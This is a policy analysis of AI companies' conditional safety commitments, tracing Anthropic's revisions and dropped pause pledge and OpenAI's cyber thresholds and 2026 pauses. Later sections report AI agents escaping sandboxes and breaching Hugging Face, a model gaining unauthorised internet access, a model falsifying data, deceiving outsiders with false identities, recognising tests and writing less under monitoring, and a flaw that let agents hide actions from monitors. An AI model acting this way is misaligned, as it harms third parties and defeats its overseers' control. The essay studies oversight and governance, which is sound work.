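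Until then, a careful company might stop while a reckless one carried on. Karnofsky's remedy was an escape clause, under which a company may drop its commitments if a rival that does not share them is close to building a more capable model. In the game between two companies described earlier, this protects the company that pauses from being left with nothing. But it also restores some of the freedom that a commitment in Schelling's sense removes, and the company itself judges how close the rival is. METR suggested wording meant to make the clause embarrassing to use, since the company would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

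### Starting from a tolerable level of risk

Karnofsky gives 10% as an example of a substantial chance of success, not as the result of a calculation. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung would derive such a figure from a tolerable level of risk. Some invented numbers show how much difference deriving it this way could make.

Suppose the 0.01% limit they use as an illustration is the largest acceptable increase in the yearly chance of a successful attack. Suppose also that one person a year seriously tries to build a weapon with the model's help, and that a model at Karnofsky's tripwire raises the chance of success from almost nothing to 10%. The added risk is then about 10% a year, a thousand times the limit, and safeguards would have to defeat 99.9% of such attempts to meet it. That figure rises to about 99.99% with ten attempts a year and falls to 99% with one attempt a decade. With one attempt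 a year and no safeguards, the tripwire would have to be set at a 0.01% chance of success.

An AI company is badly placed to know how many would-be attackers there are. Koessler and colleagues point out that governments hold the intelligence about attackers, while companies know what their models can do. There are also few past incidents on which to base an estimate.

Their approach still has a clear advantage when a company faces several dangers. A company that sets separate thresholds for biology and hacking may accept quite different levels of risk in each without anyone noticing. If it estimates both risks in expected deaths or dollars, it can see where spending another million on safety would do more good.

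Someone still has to choose the limit, and other industries offer no standard figure to copy. In one survey, limits on the yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimate claim to make this choice. They also warn that the risk a company adds may look small if the company measures it against a world that already contains the models it expects from its rivals. Every company can reason this way, so each can be reckless because it expects the others to be.

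For now, the calculation is more useful for exposing assumptions than for setting a precise trigger, though it does show that a tripwire at 10% makes sense only with very strong safeguards.

### Security that a company may be unable to provide

A company may also promise a safeguard that it later finds it cannot build. Painter (2025) explained in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* why this is a particular problem for protecting model weights.

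Many companies have drawn on security levels defined by RAND, an American research institute. The third level should deter hacking groups without state backing. Higher levels are meant to stop states, and experts disagree about whether a company can do that, or for how long. Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) quotes RAND's view that the highest level "is currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. A company that promises this level of security at some capability threshold may in effect have promised to stop development there.

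The security requirements are hardest for small firms to meet. According to Painter, some companies reach the frontier of AI research with fewer than 30 employees. One person told him that meeting the requirements might mean halting research and moving the whole team onto security.

It is also becoming harder to tell when a model needs the strict security. Companies have mostly argued that their models are safe because they fail difficult tasks. METR built a set of AI research tasks meant to take a skilled person eight hours, and by early 2025 models did about as well on them as people did in their first two hours. Painter expected models to master eight-hour tasks before long. After that, a company would have to assume that its model has the dangerous ability and show that its controls work, and he worried that those controls would not be ready.

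Competition makes the promise even harder to keep. After the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, Painter heard more questions about what a company should do if models elsewhere were already dangerous. He thought it quite likely that developers would feel pressure to cross their own red lines because another developer had. If that happened, he wanted them to admit they were no longer managing the risk adequately. Governments could then require all companies to follow rules that none would follow alone.

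### Triggers that came and went

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on an online forum, presents a harsher objection. It imagines promises people might have made in 2020 to pause if a model deceived people, pretended to share its developers' aims, broke out of containment in a toy example, or showed some ability to carry out tasks on its own as an agent. The post argues that models have since done all of these things or come close, and that nobody has paused. It calls for a pause until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and companies have fully adopted them.

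This doesn't by itself show bad faith, because nobody made those promises. The first company policies date from late 2023, and whoever wrote the 2020 list already knew what models would later do.

In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the company was bound by its policy. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected such commitments to work mainly through regulation, and had generally mentioned escape clauses. His 2024 paper supports him on both points. But in its opening definition the developer delays work until the safeguards are ready, so a reader could fairly have expected a company to do this whatever its rivals did. As of 2026, according to Karnofsky, promising laws often required companies to have a policy of this kind, but none had come close to requiring ambitious safeguards or a pause.

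Some of the imagined triggers were poor. "Some degree of agentic capabilities" describes any assistant that can write and run a program, and fails Karnofsky's test of a plausible route to serious harm. An escape in a toy example shows that a model might try to escape, but not that it could succeed against real defences. The trigger about deception is harder to dismiss, because a model that hides its aims might also hide its abilities, which would undermine the tests behind every other tripwire.

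People may also have had good reasons to change their minds. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single "risk line" that companies would cross early enough to prevent serious harm, yet late enough that governments would heed a warning. He describes a "grey zone" in which a company cannot show that the risk is low and nobody can show that it is high. Anthropic, where he now works, had spent more than nine months in that position over biological weapons. The 2020 list has the same flaw, since its author admits that people could argue about whether models had reached the milestones. The post proposes pausing whenever a model looks potentially dangerous, but that would give up much of the agreement between optimists and pessimists that made conditional promises attractive.

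Still, a company has a financial reason to draw this lesson. Karnofsky reports enormous pressure inside Anthropic to conclude that its models lacked the abilities that would have forced a pause, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists this incentive among Anthropic's justifications for changing its policy. When one company writes the trigger, interprets the test and revises the rule, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a revision reflects a lesson or an excuse. They could judge better if the company stated in advance what evidence would justify moving a trigger, and let someone else decide whether that evidence had been found.

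## Anthropic's thresholds and its dropped pause pledge

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version. The revisions show how one company changed its triggers and the actions attached to them as its models came closer to the abilities it had worried about.

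### The safety levels of 2023

Anthropic's policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, with ASL-3 stricter than ASL-2. If a model passed a certain level of ability, such as enough skill in biology to help someone build a weapon, Anthropic had to introduce the next set of protections against misuse and theft of the weights. According to GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, Anthropic also promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. It kept this promise through three revisions of the policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opens with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable.

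Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them, so it had promised to stop at levels whose requirements it had not yet written. In the post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had expected some of the later safeguards to be difficult or impossible for one company, and had hoped that governments would be ready to help by the time they were needed. Its ability to keep the promise therefore depended partly on governments that had made no commitment.

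The early policy also set exact numbers, which made lapses easy to spot. It required Anthropic to test its models every three months and leave a safety margin for a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that its latest tests had run three days late, that some had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, and that it had not designed the tests in one area to establish the margin. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. In the new version it lengthened the interval to six months and dropped the fixed margin, because nobody could yet predict the right one. Both changes are defensible, since rushing tests makes them worse, but outsiders cannot easily tell when a margin described in general terms is too thin.

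Anthropic also changed some of the triggers in these years. In 2023, a model that could copy itself and keep running without human help would have triggered stricter safeguards. From October 2024, the same ability only prompted further tests and faster preparation, because Anthropic had decided that the levels of this ability it first considered did not warrant ASL-3. In the same revision, it added a trigger for models that greatly speed up AI research, and in March 2025 it added one for models that help state weapons programmes. It also dropped a commitment that March to define the tests for each new safety level by the time it had built models at the level below.

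### Acting on doubt in May 2025

Version 2.0, the October 2024 revision, reversed the burden of proof. Anthropic now had to show that a model was far enough below each threshold, rather than rely on tests fixed in advance. If it had not yet shown this, it had to add the safeguards. It added these safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

Anthropic began work on its ASL-3 protections before any of its models required them. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7, its most recent model at the time, did not require ASL-3, but there was a growing risk that one of the next models would. The protections mainly address chemical and biological weapons in the hands of people with modest resources and expertise. Classifiers, which are separate AI models, screen users' requests and Claude's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic's plans from October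 2024 also included limits on access, slower monitoring to catch misuse that the first filters miss, quick fixes when someone bypasses the filters, and a rule that more than one person must authorise access to the model's weights.

 

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard. The threats it covered had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and now excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the danger came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. That is plausible for amateur weapon-makers, but the company relaxed the requirement in the same month it took effect.

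Anthropic later described the evidence on biological risk as a "zone of ambiguity", much like Karnofsky's grey zone. By February 2026 its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, but these results did not show whether the risk was high or low. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results remained ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended.

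An example with invented numbers shows why easy tests leave a company in this position. Suppose the company initially estimates a 20% chance that a new model could really help a beginner build a weapon. A model with that ability would always pass a set of biology questions, but 80% of models without it would pass too. After a pass, the chance rises only to about 24%, since 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 0.24. A company that waits for proof, say a 90% chance, would not add the safeguards, but one that must act unless the chance is below 5% would have to add them.

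A threshold is a weaker signal to others if a company acts before it is sure the threshold has been crossed. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but found that it could not make a strong case to them while it was unsure itself.

By February 2026 Anthropic had the same doubt about its threshold for AI research. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. A report is an easy precaution, but at higher levels, doubt alone might have required safeguards that no company could build. Anthropic would then have had to pause under its pledge, even though no one had shown that the model was dangerous.

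### Version 3.0 and the condition about a lead

On 24 February, two weeks after that report, Anthropic replaced the policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. At the threshold for automated AI research, for example, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that even top-tier states could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, assess its models' behaviour and publish the findings.

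Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has or is about to have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

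Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is when a pause would hurt Anthropic most. In May 2025, Anthropic had to act because it was unsure about a model. Under version 3.0, by contrast, it has no duty to delay if it is unsure about its competitors, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either promise applies. In April it added that it remained free to pause in other circumstances, but this is not a commitment in Schelling's sense because it removes none of the company's options.

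Anthropic replaced the pledge with a commitment to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap whose goals it grades publicly. If a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, an outside reviewer must see the fuller version and publish comments. If the company justifies a risky decision largely by pointing to its rivals, it must compare their safeguards with its own and describe what it has done to seek regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must then approve the report. This provision resembles METR's proposal for an escape clause that a company would be embarrassed to use.

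### The charge and the reply

Critics objected most to the loss of the pledge itself. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. In a list of complaints reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin said Anthropic had abandoned its commitments to slow down or stop on its own when it could not give enough assurance about risk.

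Anthropic's main defence is that a pause by one developer could leave the world less safe, because developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also cited a political climate hostile to regulation, and said that defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to make compliance easy would have defeated their purpose. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, answered Calvin by listing decisions such as delaying Mythos, supporting export controls and refusing to sell to companies based in China. thezvi accepts that these decisions came at substantial cost.

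Those decisions are evidence that Anthropic will give up money for safety. They are weaker evidence that it would act on a preset trigger, because a company that is cautious by choice can later choose otherwise. The argument about a one-sided pause has some force, but any of Anthropic's rivals could make it too, and it depends on how much good Anthropic does by staying at the frontier, which the company is poorly placed to judge impartially.

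Anthropic withdrew the pledge before it had to keep it, so nobody can know whether it would have paused. It wrote in February that the situation it feared, pausing while careless rivals went ahead, had not yet arisen. The policy did make the company build ASL-3 safeguards, at a cost it later called reasonable, but the company dropped the more demanding obligation when it saw that it would soon apply.

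Defenders also say a safety policy has to be revisable. In 2023 language models were essentially chat programs, and by 2026 they could use computers and carry out long tasks alone. That is a good reason to rewrite tests and safeguards, but a weaker reason to let the company cancel its promises at short notice. Anthropic's board approves changes after consulting the trust, and the company may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. A notice period, or a requirement for outside consent to any weakening, would have let the company revise the policy as it learned while making its promises harder to abandon.

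The softer approach has had at least one success. In February Anthropic set a goal of finding ways round its biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met the goal in October, almost three months early. Anthropic chose the goal and graded the result, so this shows that a public target can speed up work the company already wanted to do.

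### The thresholds after February

Anthropic kept capability thresholds in version 3.0 and continued to revise them. It calls the two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and CB-2. The wording in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, differs from February's in two of the three cases below.

| Threshold | February 2026 | July 2026 |
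|---|---|---|
| CB-1, known types of weapon | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | Unchanged |
| CB-2, novel weapons | Significantly helps, for example, expert-backed teams with moderate resources to cause damage far beyond that of Covid-19 | Can replace the scarce specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need, for weapons that could do as much damage as Covid-19 or more |
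| Automated AI research | Could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress, plausibly because of automation |

The July change to CB-2 raised one requirement and lowered another. Replacing a specialist is harder than helping significantly, so a model could meet that part of the February wording but not July's. But the damage required is now lower. Anthropic said it made the change to more closely match the threat it was worried about.

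The research threshold is based on how fast models' abilities improve, not on how much work each researcher finishes. If models normally improve each year by the equivalent of a ninefold increase in scale, doubling the pace means the equivalent of an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Anthropic compares the pace with what it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. AI could therefore do a great deal of the research without meeting the threshold, if other causes slowed progress as much as AI sped it up. Anthropic wants to detect the start of runaway improvement, which it admitted in July had proved difficult to define.

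In September, Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5.5 past CB-1 but not CB-2 in the model's system card, which reports its test results. Anthropic also found no sustained doubling in the speed of research. It estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

### A threshold met by expectation

That judgement lasted less than two months. In November METR published a study for which Anthropic provided internal data and staff interviews. METR estimated that the pace of improvement was roughly twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. A threshold of exactly two is of limited use when the measurement is this uncertain.

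In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from the unpublished version of Anthropic's August report, in which the company had judged the factor to be below two. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold in July.

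Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and its prospectus records how its position changed. On 2 November the company warned that it might "imminently" meet the threshold, and acknowledged that it had previously noticed an acceleration only afterwards. On 9 November it judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain. The next day it declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The two judgements are compatible because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research.

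The words "observe or expect" made the November declaration possible. They let the company act before slow-moving benchmarks confirm a change, which gives it more time to respond, but they also make the decision harder to check. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant, and that it kept METR from publishing some of its forecasts. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify. He argued that full disclosure could show others how to go faster, and promised a report on where the company stood against its policy.

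Meeting the threshold called for the security projects, logging and assessments in Anthropic's own plan. It called for a delay only if one of the two conditions about competitors held. Anthropic was considering a further revision to preserve human control over the development of its models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. At the end of November it announced a short waiting period and a training delay, which Amodei called proactive in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

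### The claim about nine companies

Some critics make the charge against the whole industry. A photo caption in *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, a September 2026 opinion piece in The Business Times, claims that nine of the 12 leading AI companies set thresholds and then moved them as competition increased. The caption names neither the nine companies nor a source, and the figure remains unverified. The *International AI Safety Report*'s count of 12 companies does not support the claim, because an updated policy can be stricter as well as looser.

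Checking the claim would require identifying the nine, comparing their old and new wording, and showing that competition caused the changes. Anthropic partly fits the claim, because it gave its rivals' behaviour as a main reason for rewriting its policy. That rewrite also narrowed the threshold now called CB-1, which had covered radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical and biological ones. Between February and July, however, the company did not change CB-1 and both tightened and loosened CB-2, and in November it declared its research threshold met. Its largest retreat was from what it had promised to do after a threshold was crossed, which a count of moved thresholds could miss.

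## OpenAI's cyber thresholds and the pauses of 2026

When OpenAI's Astra model approached the highest danger level in the company's written policy in August 2026, that policy still contained an instruction to halt development. Anthropic had dropped its own pause pledge six months earlier, so Astra was a rare chance to see what a leading developer does when such an instruction may apply. OpenAI stopped part of the work, continued the rest under stricter controls, and began releasing the model within four weeks.

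### High and Critical

OpenAI first published its policy in December 2023. The second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research, and sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for each area.

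A High model significantly increases a danger that already exists. In cybersecurity, it removes the bottlenecks that limit how many attacks people can mount, for instance by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. As in biology, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing such a model and must keep it secure during development. For cybersecurity, OpenAI also needs safeguards in case the model acts in ways its developers did not intend (misalignment) before using it internally on a large scale. According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, no other area triggers that requirement.

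A Critical model creates a danger with no ready precedent. A model reaches this level in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them (zero-day exploits). It also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Until OpenAI has specified what safeguards and security would be good enough, the framework requires it to "halt further development".

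OpenAI can therefore end the halt by writing the missing standard itself. It had not written one in 2025, and AI Lab Watch listed the response to Critical models among the issues the company had yet to resolve. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical threshold.

The two cyber thresholds, High and Critical, are also closer together than their names suggest. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* described a High model as one that could develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. A Critical model differs mostly in how many systems it can exploit, how severe the flaws are and how little human help it needs. Schelling expected limits based on degree, like these, to invite argument.

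To decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI first runs automated tests and compares the scores with levels it has set in advance. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the results and can order deeper studies. The group weighs all the evidence instead of following the scores mechanically. It then makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. The group may consult outside experts, but they have no veto. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for handling the most serious risks.

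### When a rival is less careful

The 2025 version also added an adjustment clause. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Rodriguez (2026), in a podcast episode for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, paraphrases the rule as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well," which leaves out the conditions. OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that relaxing its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly acknowledge the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

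These conditions are weakest when the rival has been most reckless. If a rival published the weights of a Critical hacking model with no protection, almost any safeguard OpenAI used would be more protective, and OpenAI could argue that its own model adds little danger because attackers already have the rival's. The duty to announce the change would still matter.

Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions without any announcement. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from comparable models that other companies have already released. Koessler and colleagues had warned that such a baseline makes each company's contribution to the risk look small.

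OpenAI did not invoke the adjustment clause in any of its three posts about Astra in August and early September. It claimed its safeguards met its own standard. Competition may have affected the timing of the release, but there is no sign that OpenAI formally relaxed a requirement because of a rival.

### From the first High model to Hugging Face

In February 2026, OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, applying the label to its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as a precaution. It had already begun planning as though each new model could reach High, so the label caused no visible halt. OpenAI released the model with the safeguards for that level and strengthened them with each later launch, as its framework had promised.

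In July OpenAI was testing agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) on hacking exercises from an academic benchmark called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to stay in isolated environments, but some got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The attack took place on 11–13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

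METR investigated independently and published its findings on 26 August. It reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were trying more to find out how the exercise scored them than to steal the answers.

Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical. The framework had nonetheless described much of this danger at the High level, where a model able to act on its own for long periods and get past monitoring or isolation could undermine OpenAI's ability to manage every other risk. The matching requirement covered large-scale internal deployment. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal use and large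 training runs, and had not applied it to every run in which a model used tools.

OpenAI later tested the safeguards its public products had in July and concluded that they would have prevented the incident. If so, OpenAI had protected its public products better than its own laboratory. A capability threshold alone could not have fixed that, because the problem was where OpenAI applied its safeguards.

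### Astra reaches Critical

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber capabilities. It had concluded this the night before, after several days of tests and expert assessment. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, extended monitoring to all of Astra's work as an agent, and planned tests with government agencies and safety organisations.

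Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required, but the framework's word was "halt". OpenAI has a reasonable defence, since it did not yet know that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, and another passage calls only for additional safeguards when a model is forecast to reach it. Still, OpenAI chose the milder of two readings and continued work that met the new controls.

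OpenAI also hadn't finished the update it had expected to make first. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was still rewriting the framework because its models were now reaching levels it had mostly imagined in 2023.

On 1 September OpenAI declared that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) presents the evidence. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because its training data might have included those flaws, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that became known more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system.

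The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, and OpenAI could have argued that these results fell short of that. It chose the stricter reading this time, which is to its credit, though the label has some advertising value for a company that also sells security tools.

OpenAI said in the same announcement that Astra's safeguards were already good enough for release. It had trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate filters and monitoring were meant to catch harmful requests that the model failed to refuse. OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that the safeguards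 might mistakenly slow or stop ordinary users' legitimate tasks.

Rollout began on 3 September. In its framework, OpenAI had promised to have adequate safeguards for a Critical model, not to keep it off the market. OpenAI wrote the standard for Astra and also judged that Astra had met it.

### The pauses and their causes

OpenAI's first pause came immediately after the Hugging Face incident, when the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the work piece by piece to decide what could safely resume.

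OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. The 18 August post gave two reasons for slowing down: the incident and the early evidence about Astra. The incident looks like the main cause of the two-week pause, because the September post attributed the pause to the incident alone and gave its purpose as hardening the training systems.

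OpenAI held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning for longer because it first wanted tighter security and more evidence from smaller runs that the models behaved as intended. The large run restarted on 28 August, while some smaller experiments stayed on hold. OpenAI formally declared Astra Critical four days later, so the declaration was not the tripwire for the halt.

In a further incident on 20 September, a research model in training exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models. The company had teams of agents attack its own research systems, and the agents found unknown flaws that let them escape isolation and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed training on 1 October.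 The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that the pause lasted 11 days.

During that pause, on 28 September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

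| What OpenAI stopped | When | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs with code execution or internet tools | After the July attack | Incident |
| Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks, announced 18 August | Incident, with early evidence about Astra as a further reason |
| Astra work that fell short of stricter controls | From 7 August | Written threshold |
| The largest planned training run | Until 28 August | Mixed: security after the incident, and a need for more evidence of alignment |
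| Training and internal use of frontier models | 20 September to 1 October | Incident |
| Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Reported 28 September | Failed alignment tests |

Only the 7 August pause happened mainly because of a written capability threshold. The framework counts good alignment as a possible safeguard for a dangerous model, so shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was consistent with it. But it sets no pass mark for alignment tests, so nobody outside OpenAI could have predicted from the text which result would stop a release.

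OpenAI has since moved towards rules that apply at each stage of development. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument about risk, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI treated full safety cases as an aspiration and was still working on a framework to codify the practice. Because such a rule would cover every frontier run, it would not depend on anyone noticing that a model had crossed a threshold.

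OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, set out protections for research, internal use and release. According to a Chinese report on it, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and can cut off a research run's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. OpenAI accepted that requiring more evidence during training would slow releases.

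Some evidence suggests that the new monitoring works. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the July incident with the new system running. The system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. A replay is an easy test because the designers knew what they were looking for. The September incident was a better test. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

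On 22 October, outside reviewers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported weaknesses they had found during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

### What the outside testers could tell

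Rodriguez's harsher charge is that OpenAI released Astra even though the testers had reported that they "couldn't tell whether Astra was safe". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which the company published on the day the rollout began, includes the findings of two outside testers.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Astra also wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it was set to think. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo did not consider the low rates substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

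The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra sometimes attacked software projects outside the exercise, and even created false identities to deceive their developers. It did this in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often suspected that the exercise was simulated, and the institute could not say how far that explained Astra's behaviour. In a separate evaluation, the institute found no instance of Astra sabotaging AI safety research.

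The institute published its own findings on 28 September. The Next Web reported that they showed a pre-release Astra, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, completing such an attack in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither figure is in the system card's summary of the institute's work. The comparison is awkward for OpenAI, which had presented Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope.

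Rodriguez's claim is therefore close to what Apollo said about its own tests, but too broad about "the testers" and about whether Astra was "safe". The institute saw harmful behaviour in simulation and was unsure whether the same would happen outside one. Rodriguez is right that OpenAI had both sets of findings when it went ahead.

As further evidence, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with both models, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. It also planted tempting but forbidden targets in very hard hacking exercises. Sol attacked them in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did. But the company ran these tests on its own model, and the monitoring that was supposed to catch any remaining problems had become less reliable. Monitors partly depend on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before answering.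 In one evaluation, telling Astra that a monitor was present could make it write disproportionately less. On 9 September, six days after release, OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of limitations and stated that an absence of observed failures did not establish reliability across settings.

### How much the threshold restrained OpenAI

The evidence that the threshold worked is that OpenAI took measures it would probably have preferred to avoid. After 7 August it required monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools; the earlier rule had covered only training and evaluations. It estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computation being monitored, and on 18 August a significant number of workloads were still on hold. Restricting the advanced cyber tools also limited what OpenAI could sell at launch. The category had existed since 2023, so OpenAI didn't have to invent a response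 during a crisis.

OpenAI declared the highest danger level, Critical, on a Tuesday and began the rollout that Thursday, but the two-day gap is misleading because the company had been preparing for that rating since at least 7 August. The more serious problem is that OpenAI itself decided the preparation was sufficient. It defined adequate safeguards for a Critical model while getting that model ready for sale, and released it although one outside tester could draw no conclusion about its alignment and another had seen it attack forbidden targets.

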